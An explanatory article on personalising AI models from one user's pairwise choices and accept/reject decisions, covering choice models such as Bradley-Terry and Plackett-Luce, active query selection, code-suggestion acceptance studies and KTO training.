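# Learning one user's preferences from pairwise choices and accept/reject decisions

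## How a model learns from one user's choices

Preference-based personalisation adapts a model to one person using that person's choices among the model's outputs. Suppose a user asks an assistant how compound interest works. The assistant shows two answers, one three sentences long and the other a full page with a worked example, and the user picks the short one. This choice is evidence that the user prefers brevity, but the user may have rejected the long answer because of its example instead. When the user asks about mortgages a minute later, the assistant tests which it was by showing two short answers, only one of which contains an example.

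Learning from choices helps with tasks where people recognise what they want but can't produce it, because the user never has to describe or write a good answer. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh) gives the example of a digital artist who sees at once that a rendered surface is too shiny but doesn't know how the renderer's settings interact. The artist picks the better image from each pair the program shows, and the program uses these choices to search through the settings.

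### The four steps

These systems repeatedly show the user something, record the response, update an estimate of the user's tastes, and choose what to show next.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces a tutoring benchmark built around this loop. The tutor has six teaching styles, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet. A simulated student asks 24 questions in a session. For each question, the system picks two styles and generates an answer in each, and the student chooses between them. A language model plays the students from short written profiles. The only human judgments were 204 comparisons that two of the researchers made to check how well the model played the students.

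A user's choices are easier to record than to interpret. A choice between two answers shows which one the user preferred, but not why or by how much. Users can also accept or reject a single output, such as a code suggestion, and these decisions must be interpreted differently.

The model updates a belief, which is a probability distribution over the kinds of user this person might be. Statisticians call the belief before a choice the prior and the belief after it the posterior. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next choice. Suppose half of earlier users liked short answers and half liked long ones, so the prior for a new user is fifty-fifty. Suppose also that people who like short answers pick the short one four times in five, and people who like long answers pick it one time in five, because people sometimes misclick or skim. After one short pick, the probability that the new user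 likes short answers is 80 percent. After two in a row, it is about 94 percent. If the second pick is the long answer instead, the probability returns to 50 percent.

Puech and colleagues build their prior from past students' sessions. There are no past sessions when the first student starts, which is one form of the cold-start problem.

An assistant choosing what to show next has to combine exploitation, which means showing the outputs it currently rates highest, with exploration, which means showing outputs whose reception is uncertain in order to learn from the response. An assistant that only exploits may settle on short answers after one lucky click and never find out that this user wants detail on anything involving money. One that only explores keeps bothering the user with answers despite evidence that the user won't like them. Brochu and colleagues compared a rule that selects likely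 improvements with one that selects the most uncertain options. On their simplest test, which used a mathematical function in place of a person, the first rule did better after 20 questions than the second did after 50.

More elaborate planning has shown less benefit so far. Puech and colleagues tried a rule that shows a worse pair now if the student's choice is expected to lead to better pairs later in the session. Compared with showing the two styles with the highest estimated ratings, this rule cut the avoidable loss by half a percent, which is within the noise. One reason may be that the simpler rule also shows two different answers, so every choice provides some information anyway.

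Choosing the question for what its answer will contribute is what makes a method active. A system that only logs whatever its users happen to click is passive, however clever the statistics afterwards. To be personal, a method also has to keep an estimate for one user and steer that user's outputs by it. Plenty of active methods don't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, picked the comparisons on which their learned predictors disagreed most, but the people answering were contractors who judged a shared task, and nobody's individual taste was at stake. (In some of their tasks, picking questions this way made the results worse.)

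### One reward model for everybody, or one for each user

The usual way of training an assistant doesn't account for individual users' preferences. Developers normally begin with supervised tuning, in which they train the policy, the model that produces outputs, to reproduce example answers that they treat as correct. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any given output. The policy then produces many new outputs, far more than annotators could rate, so the reward model scores them instead, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

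Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, whereas a personal reward model predicts one user's ratings. Pooling comparisons does little harm when people want roughly the same thing and their choices differ only because of inattention, but it fails when they want opposite things.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the failure with two groups of users, one preferring detailed responses and the other concise ones. If the groups are equal in size, each kind of response wins half of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model that gives each response a single score has to score both kinds equally. Those scores summarize the pooled data correctly but don't help predict what any of these users will choose. Users who didn't care about length and clicked at random would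 produce the same even split.

When groups differ in size, the pooled model favours the larger one. If seventy users in a hundred want detailed answers and the rest want short ones, the policy learns to write at length, and the other thirty always get longer answers than they want. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested this with two groups of users in varying proportions. The single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences, and policies trained against it did relatively poorly for that group, as judged by GPT-4. Compromising between the groups can also fail, since an answer of medium length can be too long for one and too short for the other. In experiments with simulated robots, Poddar and colleagues found that policies trained on an averaged reward could fail by the standards of every group.

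The tutoring benchmark measures the loss for simulated students. Its score runs from 0, for showing random pairs of styles, to 100, for always showing the two answers that the student likes best. Puech and colleagues showed everybody in three new groups the one pair of styles that had worked best for the students used during development. It scored 5, 17 and 22. Using one fixed pair per student scored 76, 66 and 68, but these figures overstate the benefit of personalisation because the researchers chose each student's pair in hindsight. Their learning method, which had to discover each student's tastes as it went, scored between 44 and 48.

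Few users will make enough choices to train a separate reward model for each of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) says this usually takes thousands of data points per user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that methods can work with less data by placing each user's reward in a low-dimensional space that all users share. They learn from many people what people tend to differ about, so a new user only has to make enough choices to fix a position in that space. Shenfeld and colleagues use 10 to 20 questions.

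Data from other users is therefore still useful, because it shows how people differ. Carrying over only their average is risky. One method in the tutoring benchmark learned the average of earlier students and started each new student near it. On one group of students it scored 23, against 30 for a method that started afresh with each student. On the other two groups it scored about ten points higher than that method, so the effect of starting near the average depends on who the new students are. In Puech and colleagues' own method, the spread of earlier students around their average was important. When they replaced that spread with a single narrow type of student, the avoidable loss rose by 9 to 30 percent across the three groups.

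### The fast loop and the slow loop

When the estimate of the user changes, the policy's outputs have to change too. In the fast loop, the updated estimate guides the outputs while the policy's weights (the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine its behaviour) stay fixed. In the slow loop, developers change the weights by retraining the policy on feedback, then gather more feedback on the new version.

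Puech and colleagues use one of the lightest ways to steer a language model. Each teaching style is a standing instruction to the same model, and the estimate determines which two instructions to use. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model chooses each token, which is a word or part of one. The language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. T-POP adds a score from a small reward model of the user to that probability and selects the candidate with the highest total. It generates two answers in parallel this way. One follows the current estimate as closely as possible (exploitation), while the other gets a bonus for tokens about which the reward model is still uncertain (exploration). The user picks one, and the reward model retrains in the background on all the choices so far while the assistant goes on answering. Only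 the reward model's weights change during this process. In these experiments, GPT-4o played the user.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and adjusted its weights to increase predicted reward, contractors compared new pairs of clips, and the reward model was refitted to their answers. A policy in training tends to find behaviour that its reward model overrates, and fresh comparisons of the agent's current behaviour kept it from exploiting these errors.

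The fast loop suits a single user because it can respond after one click, one copy of the model serves everybody, and a mistaken estimate is easy to discard. But it can only produce behavior that the fixed model can already be steered toward. Puech and colleagues' system, for example, can't offer a student a teaching style beyond its six. Retraining can go further, but it is hard to justify for one person. Qu and colleagues consider separate tuning for each user too slow for new users, and Shenfeld and colleagues add that training and maintaining so many models is expensive.

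A system can also combine the loops. Poddar and colleagues train a policy once on many users' preferences, with an estimate of the user as an extra input. The compute-heavy retraining happens in advance, so a new user's choices only need to set that input.

### From psychology to language models

In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to use paired choices to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer who judges the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone took more frequent flips to indicate that the two specimens were closer in quality. The law applied first to a single observer. Thurstone thought it safe to extend it to a group of judges only "if the group is not split in some curious way", which rules out a group of users with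 opposite tastes in length.

A year later Ernst Zermelo developed a closely related model to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it took their name, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts. Most of the systems described here use the Bradley–Terry model to turn ratings into probabilities of choice. Its early users had other purposes, and Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications.

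This older work mostly scaled or ranked a given set of items. In the 2000s, machine learning researchers began using comparisons to search for good items. In 2007, Brochu and colleagues deliberately avoided learning all of an artist's tastes, since learning precisely what the artist dislikes wastes the artist's time. The dueling bandit problem followed two years later. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options it chooses. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed dueling bandits problem*, recommend it for things with no natural scale of quality, such as the taste of food. Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, focus on search engines,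 whose operators can infer comparisons from how people use the results, without asking them anything.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train deep neural networks in 2017. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a handwritten reward, from about an hour of human feedback. Developers later applied the same method to language models, and RLHF became a standard part of building chat assistants. The focus on individual users was largely lost, because annotators made the comparisons and the goal was one assistant for everybody.

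Work on personalised language models has since returned to learning individual users' preferences. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) connects this work to the growing argument that a single aggregate preference is not enough when users disagree systematically. Most experiments in this work use simulated users, but Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on real people, who preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time. But in November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* still described the dominant alignment methods as learning a single policy for all users.

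## What a pairwise choice or a ranking reveals

To learn from a choice, a system needs a choice model, a formula that turns utilities into the probability of each answer. An output's utility is a number standing for how much this user values it. For two outputs A and B with utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The number b measures how reliably the user's answers follow the user's utilities. Suppose a user values a short explanation one unit more than a long one. With b = 1, the user picks the short one 73 percent of the time, and with b = 4, 98 percent of the time; the remaining picks are feedback noise.

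One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the user forms a fresh impression of each output, equal to its utility plus a random error, and picks the output with the higher impression. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process leads to the formula when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Smaller errors correspond to a larger b. Thurstone's older law uses errors that follow a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve.

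A learning system uses the formula to find utilities that make the recorded choices likely. If a user picks A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting value of b times the gap is about 1. After a single comparison, the best fit is an absurd, infinitely large gap in favour of the winner, so a system with little data needs a prior to keep its estimates reasonable.

### What choices leave open

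The formula uses only the difference between utilities, so a user with utilities of 9 and 8 for two answers chooses exactly like a user with utilities of −8 and −9. Yet the first user would be happy with either answer, while the second would rather have neither. Statisticians handle this by convention, for example by setting one answer's utility to zero. This doesn't affect predictions about choices, but the assistant still can't tell whether either answer is worth showing. Accept/reject signals can help because they depend on whether an answer meets the user's threshold for accepting it.

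Choices can't separate the scale of utility from the noise level either, because the formula contains only the product of the utility gap and b. A gap of 4 with b = 1 gives 98 percent, and so does a gap of 1 with b = 4, even though the first user has a strong preference but clicks carelessly and the second has a mild preference and clicks with care. More comparisons don't help, since multiplying all of a user's utilities by four and dividing b by four leaves every choice probability unchanged. Developers usually set b to 1, so differences in noise appear as differences in the estimated utilities. They can then learn that one of a user's utility gaps is twice another, but not that one user cares more than another.

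As with the users who disagreed about length, an even split in pooled choices can come from two opposed camps or from random clicking. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add a third source, people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it, and prove that the three can't be distinguished from anonymous forced choices. Asking the same person twice helps reveal opposed camps, because each member gives the same answer both times. Letting people abstain reveals who has no preference. In simulations built to match the theory, a rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the disagreement away, personalise, or ask again. A rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably decided correctly.

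A personal system records who made each choice, so two groups of users with opposite preferences won't look like one indecisive user. But without a "no preference" button, it can't distinguish a user who is torn between two answers from one who sees no difference between them.

### At most one bit per choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two outputs has two possible answers, so it can't carry more than one bit, however long or complicated the outputs are. Noise reduces the amount further. Slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* express the information as the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the user's utilities were known.

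Suppose a system considers it equally likely that the user values A one unit more than B, or B one unit more than A. It then has one bit of uncertainty about which the user will choose. With b = 4, noise accounts for 0.13 bits of this, so the choice provides 0.87 bits about the user's taste. With b = 1, noise accounts for 0.84 bits and the choice provides 0.16, less than a fifth as much.

Comparing an output with itself reveals nothing about the user's preferences, because the answer is unpredictable only due to noise. A comparison whose winner the system can already predict reveals almost nothing either. Active query selection tries to avoid both kinds of comparison.

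The limit gives a lower bound on how many questions a system needs. A student could rank the tutor's six teaching styles in any of 720 orders. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 9.5 bits, so the tutor needs at least ten comparisons, even if the student never misclicks.

Asking how strongly the user prefers the winner could yield more information, up to 2.3 bits per answer on a five-point scale. But people may use the scale inconsistently, and a simple method can do worse with the extra detail. In simulations, *When Less Is More* (2025) found that reducing graded answers to just the winner improved the recovered ranking when the method worked by counting up results. Discarding the grades adds no information, so the improvement reflects how badly counting handles noisy grades. A method that models the noise properly could still benefit from them.

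### Rankings

A user can also rank several outputs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an output's chance of being picked next is proportional to its strength, $e^{bu}$, where u is its utility.

Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The user puts A first with probability 4/10. B comes next with probability 3/6, and C beats D with probability 2/3. Multiplying these gives about 13 percent for the order A, B, C, D, compared with about 4 percent if all orders were equally likely. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

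Four outputs have 24 possible orders, so ranking them provides at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. Picking only the best of the four provides at most 2 bits. A full ranking also implies a winner for each of the six pairs, but these results provide less than six bits because they aren't independent. If the user ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Only 24 of the 64 ways to assign winners to six pairs form a ranking.

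Errors in the comparisons from one ranking are also correlated if the user forms a single impression of each output and sorts by it. Misreading A can then misplace it relative to B, C and D. A system that records this ranking of four outputs as six independent comparisons counts that one mistake up to three times and becomes too confident.

Plackett–Luce assumes that adding more options doesn't change the relative odds of choosing one existing option over another. The psychologist Duncan Luce published this axiom in 1959, and Hamilton and colleagues note that some researchers add his name to Bradley–Terry because of it. In the standard counterexample, a commuter takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time, and then the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom implies that the car and each bus now get a third of the trips, but the car should keep its half.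 The same problem arises when an assistant offers one short answer and two near-copies of a long one.

Rankings can still show patterns that are lost when pairwise choices are pooled. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random, but B is in the middle of every ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the hidden types in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. This matters for a personal system when it builds its prior from other people's anonymous data.

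### Outputs that are too similar or too different

For two nearly identical answers, Bradley–Terry predicts that the user is about equally likely to choose either, which seems right. The model fits less well when the answers are very different, because a user might find it hard to choose between a limerick and a legal memo even if one is somewhat closer to what the user wants. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer most confidently when two items are a moderate distance apart, because very different items lack common ground for comparison.

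Their confidence-aware response model represents outputs as points in a space, along with the user's ideal output. The closer an output is to the ideal, the more the user values it. The new part is that the error in the user's impression of an output grows with its squared distance from the ideal. If outputs A and B lie at distances $d_A$ and $d_B$, then

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_B^2 - d_A^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^4 + d_B^4}}\right)$$

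where $\sigma_0$ sets the overall noise and Φ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function.

The table is for a user whose ideal answer is 520 words long. It gives the probability that this user picks the longer answer, which is closer to the ideal in every row. It uses $\sigma_0$ = 0.25 and the logistic curve, with the fixed-noise version of Bradley–Terry set to agree on the middle row.

| Lengths compared | Fixed noise | Confidence-aware |
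|---|---|---|
| 499 and 501 words | 55% | 64% |
| 480 and 520 words | 98% | 98% |
| 10 and 990 words | almost 100% | 61% |

With fixed noise, choices between very distant outputs would count as the most reliable. The confidence-aware model avoids this, but it penalises distance from the user's ideal, which isn't quite the same as distance between the two outputs. It still gives the 520-word answer a 98 percent chance of beating a 10,000-word one. That is plausible for length, but it means the formula only partly captures the idea that very distant outputs lack common ground.

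The experiments support the method as a way to pick questions, but they don't establish whether people respond this way. Nadagouda and colleagues used simulated users for the main tests, along with the recorded choices of three real annotators, who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs of Reddit summaries. On the annotators' data, the method predicted choices about as well as an exhaustive search for good questions, and it selected each question faster. In a robot-tuning test, a program answered in place of the engineer, and its answers became more certain as the difference in quality grew, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry pattern.

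### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose answer A has 100 words and no examples, B has 200 words and one example, and C has 300 words and two examples. A user prefers the shorter answer unless the longer one has at least two more examples. This user picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each choice is sensible, but no assignment of utilities to the answers can reproduce all three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes such cycles to different features dominating different comparisons.

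Bradley–Terry rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Fang and colleagues explain that the model is this restrictive because it has only n−1 free parameters, while a table of choice probabilities for n outputs has n(n−1)/2 free entries. For 100 outputs, that is 99 parameters for 4,950 entries.

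A developer can still fit the model to such data, and the software will return utilities without an error message. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard fitting returns the utilities of the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. The closest model is the one with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

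The weights strongly affect the fit. Suppose the user in the example follows the cycle 80 percent of the time. If the system shows all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If it shows A against B eight times as often as each other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that A beats B 75 percent of the time, close to the true 80 percent, but predicts the wrong favourite in the other two pairs. A system that chooses which pairs to show therefore also affects which errors its fitted model makes.

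More data doesn't remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues generated two synthetic datasets, one that followed a Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't but had the same model as its closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The fitted utilities approached the same target in both cases, so a developer couldn't detect the problem by checking only whether the utilities converged.

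They also give a condition under which the model is safe: the preferred and rejected responses to a given request must be generated independently of each other. A dataset may violate this condition if someone produced each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

Unrecorded context causes a related failure. Someone might read on a phone 60 percent of the time and prefer short answers there by 1 unit of utility, but prefer long answers by 5 units at a desk. If this person always picks the better answer for the moment, short answers win 60 percent of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives them the higher utility, even though long answers are worth 1.4 units more on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites the general theorem that when choices depend on unseen context and the system draws pairs uniformly,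 the fitted model ranks outputs by their average chance of winning rather than their expected utility. Recording the device would fix this example.

### Display order

All these formulas treat "A or B?" and "B or A?" as the same question, but language models, which play the user in many personalisation experiments, can answer them differently. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared statements in both orders and changed its answer on about 9 percent of pairs. When identical requests were repeated, its answer changed only 1.4 percent of the time, so order explains most of the reversals.

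The effect of order varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Order determined the choice for 8 to 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent. In *PerSo* (2026), by contrast, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45 and 58 percent of the time. *PerSo* also recorded human choices, but the correct option usually came second, so those figures can't isolate the effect of order on people.

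A test that always puts the preferred reply first can hide an evaluator's bias toward the first reply. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a trained preference evaluator that scored 94.9 percent on such a test. When the researchers swapped the replies, its accuracy fell to 19.2 percent. In about three quarters of the pairs, it had favoured whichever reply came first.

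Sports statisticians add a term for home advantage to the Bradley–Terry model, and the same term can correct for a user's tendency to pick the output shown first. It raises the chance of whichever output is in the first position. If the term is 0.5, a user who values two outputs equally picks the first 62 percent of the time. The system can separate this bias from the user's taste by showing some pairs in both orders, since the advantage stays with the position when the outputs swap places. Randomising the order is simpler and stops the bias from favouring any particular output in the long run, but the bias still affects each choice, which matters when a new user has made only five.

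## What accepting or rejecting an output reveals

A code editor with an AI assistant shows suggestions in grey ahead of the cursor. The developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. Either way, the assistant gets an accept/reject signal without extra work from the developer.

The threshold model assumes that a user tends to accept an output when its utility exceeds a personal threshold. With the noise parameter b set to 1, it gives

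$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - t)}}$$

where u is the output's utility and t is the user's threshold. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with one of the two outputs replaced by the option of carrying on without a suggestion. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, likewise interpret an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion.

Suppose two developers have identical tastes, and a suggestion has a utility of 1 for both. The developer with a threshold of 0 accepts it 73 percent of the time, and the developer with a threshold of 2 accepts it 27 percent. If the assistant offers a suggestion with a utility of 2 instead, the rates rise to 88 and 50 percent. Both developers value the improvement equally, but the one with the higher threshold still looks much harder to please.

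### Why the threshold needs its own estimate

If the model used a threshold of 0 for everybody, the 27 percent acceptance rate would imply a utility of −1, and the model would have to attribute that low utility to features of the suggestions. If nearly all of them contained comments, the fitted model might show that this developer dislikes comments. A per-user intercept, a constant equal to −t that is fitted separately for each user, prevents this. It accounts for how readily the user accepts outputs in general, so the features only have to explain why the user accepts some and not others.

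Accept/reject decisions also help show whether a user would like both of two answers or neither, which pairwise choices don't show. They measure absolute quality only in a limited sense, because adding 3 to both the user's threshold and the utility of every answer changes none of the probabilities.

The threshold also moves. A tired developer near a deadline may take code that the same developer would reject on a quiet morning. It depends on the alternatives too, which Mozannar and colleagues express in time. In their model, showing a suggestion saves time on average only if the developer's probability of accepting it is above

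$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time if rejected} - \text{editing time if accepted}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly, takes 5 seconds to check and needs 10 seconds of editing if accepted. If the developer would need 30 seconds to write the code by hand, the assistant should show the suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. If writing it would take 15 seconds, the chance would have to be above 100 percent, so the suggestion is never worth showing.

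Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends heavily on what they are doing when it appears. In an earlier experiment, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, using twelve categories. Adding these labels to a model that predicted acceptance raised its accuracy from 61.9 to 83.6 percent. Ordinary usage logs don't contain such labels.

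Thresholds may also drift over months. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) warn in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* that developers may get used to a better assistant and become more demanding. An assistant could then improve steadily while its acceptance rate stayed flat.

A pairwise comparison avoids most of these problems because the user judges both outputs in the same mood and for the same task, so the threshold cancels out. Accepting or rejecting an output takes the user less effort, but each decision covers only the output that the system chose to show. A rejection doesn't reveal what the user would have accepted instead, and an assistant that hides suggestions it expects to fail gets no evidence about whether it was wrong. Each decision may also carry little information. If a user accepts one suggestion in twenty, a response provides at most 0.29 bits on average, because the system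 could nearly always have predicted it.

### Acceptance, approval and silence

Accepting an output is a decision to use it now. It differs from approval, the judgment that an output is good, which a thumbs-up button records directly. Al Awad and colleagues point out that developers may accept boilerplate they intend to edit, or reject correct code because of its style. People also accept outputs that harm them, such as code with a security flaw they haven't noticed.

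Choosing outputs by their chance of acceptance can therefore make them worse. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from Copilot logs, then gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, each cut off at every possible length. Ideally the complete solution would score highest. But when the prompt already contained the first line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring version was among the shortest fifth for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. A single token is more likely to be right than a whole function, but it saves the developer almost no work. Part of this bias toward short suggestions may come from Copilot itself, since the model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, many of which may have been short.

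A missing response is harder to interpret than an explicit accept or reject. Copilot logs a suggestion as rejected when the programmer keeps typing, so the record is the same whether the programmer read the suggestion and disliked it or never looked at it. In a chat, an answer that gets neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down is best treated as unlabeled.

Heavy editing after an acceptance is a separate signal from the acceptance itself. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many characters developers changed in the code they had accepted. Developers' average amount of editing over the previous week didn't differ significantly between suggestions they then accepted and those they rejected. Someone who rewrites much of what the assistant offers may still keep accepting its suggestions, so a system also has to record the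 edits to judge whether the code was good. The edited version and the original also form a preference pair, though the two aren't independent.

### What timing does to acceptance

Al Awad and colleagues varied when suggestions appeared and measured the effect on acceptance. They offered a plugin for the code editor VS Code to 25 researchers and developers, nine of whom used it enough to be included in the analysis. The study ran for two months in three consecutive phases. In the first, the plugin made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second, it waited for a delay that was fixed each day at between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. In the third, it adjusted the delay every minute.

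The adaptive version shortened the delay when the developer had recently accepted more suggestions and lengthened it when they had accepted fewer. A language model also classified the developer's activity each minute as writing code or debugging. The delay stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds for writing and 1.0 and 1.6 seconds for debugging.

| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejections made within 0.3 seconds |
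|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

The last column gives a share of all rejections. Al Awad and colleagues treat the suggestions rejected this way as unread, since nobody can evaluate code in 0.3 seconds. Their headline figure, a fall from 8.3 to 0.36 percent, mixes two measures. The 8.3 percent is a share of all suggestions in the first phase, and the same measure for the last phase is 0.3 percent.

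A system that ignored timing would produce badly wrong estimates from these results. To fit the increase from 4.9 to 15.4 percent, the threshold model has to raise the average suggestion's utility, or lower the threshold, by about 1.3 units, which is more than the utility of the suggestion in the example above. Yet the developers' tastes in code may not have changed at all.

The unread rejections explain little of the jump, since leaving them out of the first phase raises its acceptance rate only from 4.9 to 5.3 percent. Many other suggestions may have come at a bad moment and taken slightly longer to dismiss. But the phases weren't randomised, so the study can't separate the effect of bad timing from other possible changes over the two months, such as the developers learning to use the tool or moving on to different work. The further gain from adaptive timing is less certain because it only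 just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the test treated every suggestion as independent even though nine people supplied all the responses.

### What predicts a developer's acceptance

Jiang and colleagues studied why developers accept suggestions, using a much larger dataset of 66,239 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features, covering the developer's recent history, the project's history and the suggestion itself.

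Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion when they or their project had accepted more in the past week, and when they saw suggestions less often. Almost nothing about the immediate situation made a significant difference, including the suggestion's length, its similarity to the code before it and the time of day. The exception was the version of the editing software, and developers accepted suggestions more often in older versions. The company says that newer versions generally came with newer suggestion models, and suspects that these models hadn't kept up with changes in programming libraries.

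They then trained a small neural network on twelve of these features to predict, before a developer saw a suggestion, whether the developer would accept it. Tested on the most recent fifth of the data, the network was right 97.3 percent of the time. But developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90 percent of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, the network was right 92.2 percent of the time.

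The two most useful features were the software version, whose removal lowered accuracy on the balanced test by 9.6 points, and the developer's past acceptance rate, whose removal lowered it by 3.9. The past acceptance rate works much like a per-user intercept. It shows how readily a developer accepts suggestions, but not which kinds of code they like. A system can therefore predict acceptance very well with little information about any developer's taste.

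The content of a suggestion does matter. Mozannar and colleagues also predicted acceptance, using two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers, and measured how often their model rated a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one. The model did so 79.5 percent of the time when it used the programmer's identity and features of the suggestion, but only 63.1 percent of the time when the suggestion's features were removed. Those features included a numerical summary of the code's content and Copilot's own confidence, whereas Jiang and colleagues relied on cruder measures such as length. Adding the programmer's identity helped less, raising the score from 78.0 to 79.5 percent, but the model's inputs already included the programmer's responses to the last few suggestions.

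### Training a model on unpaired labels

Accept/reject decisions can also train the language model itself. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from pairs, makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs two outputs for the same request, which accept/reject logs rarely contain. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only one output per request and a yes or no. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

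For a request x and an output y, KTO calculates how much more likely the model has become to write y since training began:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then minimises one of two losses, depending on the label:

$$\text{accepted: } \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\right] \qquad \text{rejected: } \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\right]$$

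Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point z is the average of r over the outputs the current model would write.

At the start, r and z are both 0, so every example has a loss of 0.5 when both λs are 1. Suppose that β is 0.1, z stays at 0, and training raises r to 10 for an accepted answer of 200 tokens, which makes each token about 5 percent more likely on average. The loss for that answer falls to 0.27. If the user had rejected the answer, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.73. The reference point z discourages the model from raising r for everything it writes, because z then rises as well and the loss doesn't improve.

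KTO's loss also levels off at both extremes, so examples that the model already fits very well or very poorly have little effect on training. This limits the harm from misclicks, but it also makes it harder to learn a user's real but unusual tastes, which a personal system needs to learn.

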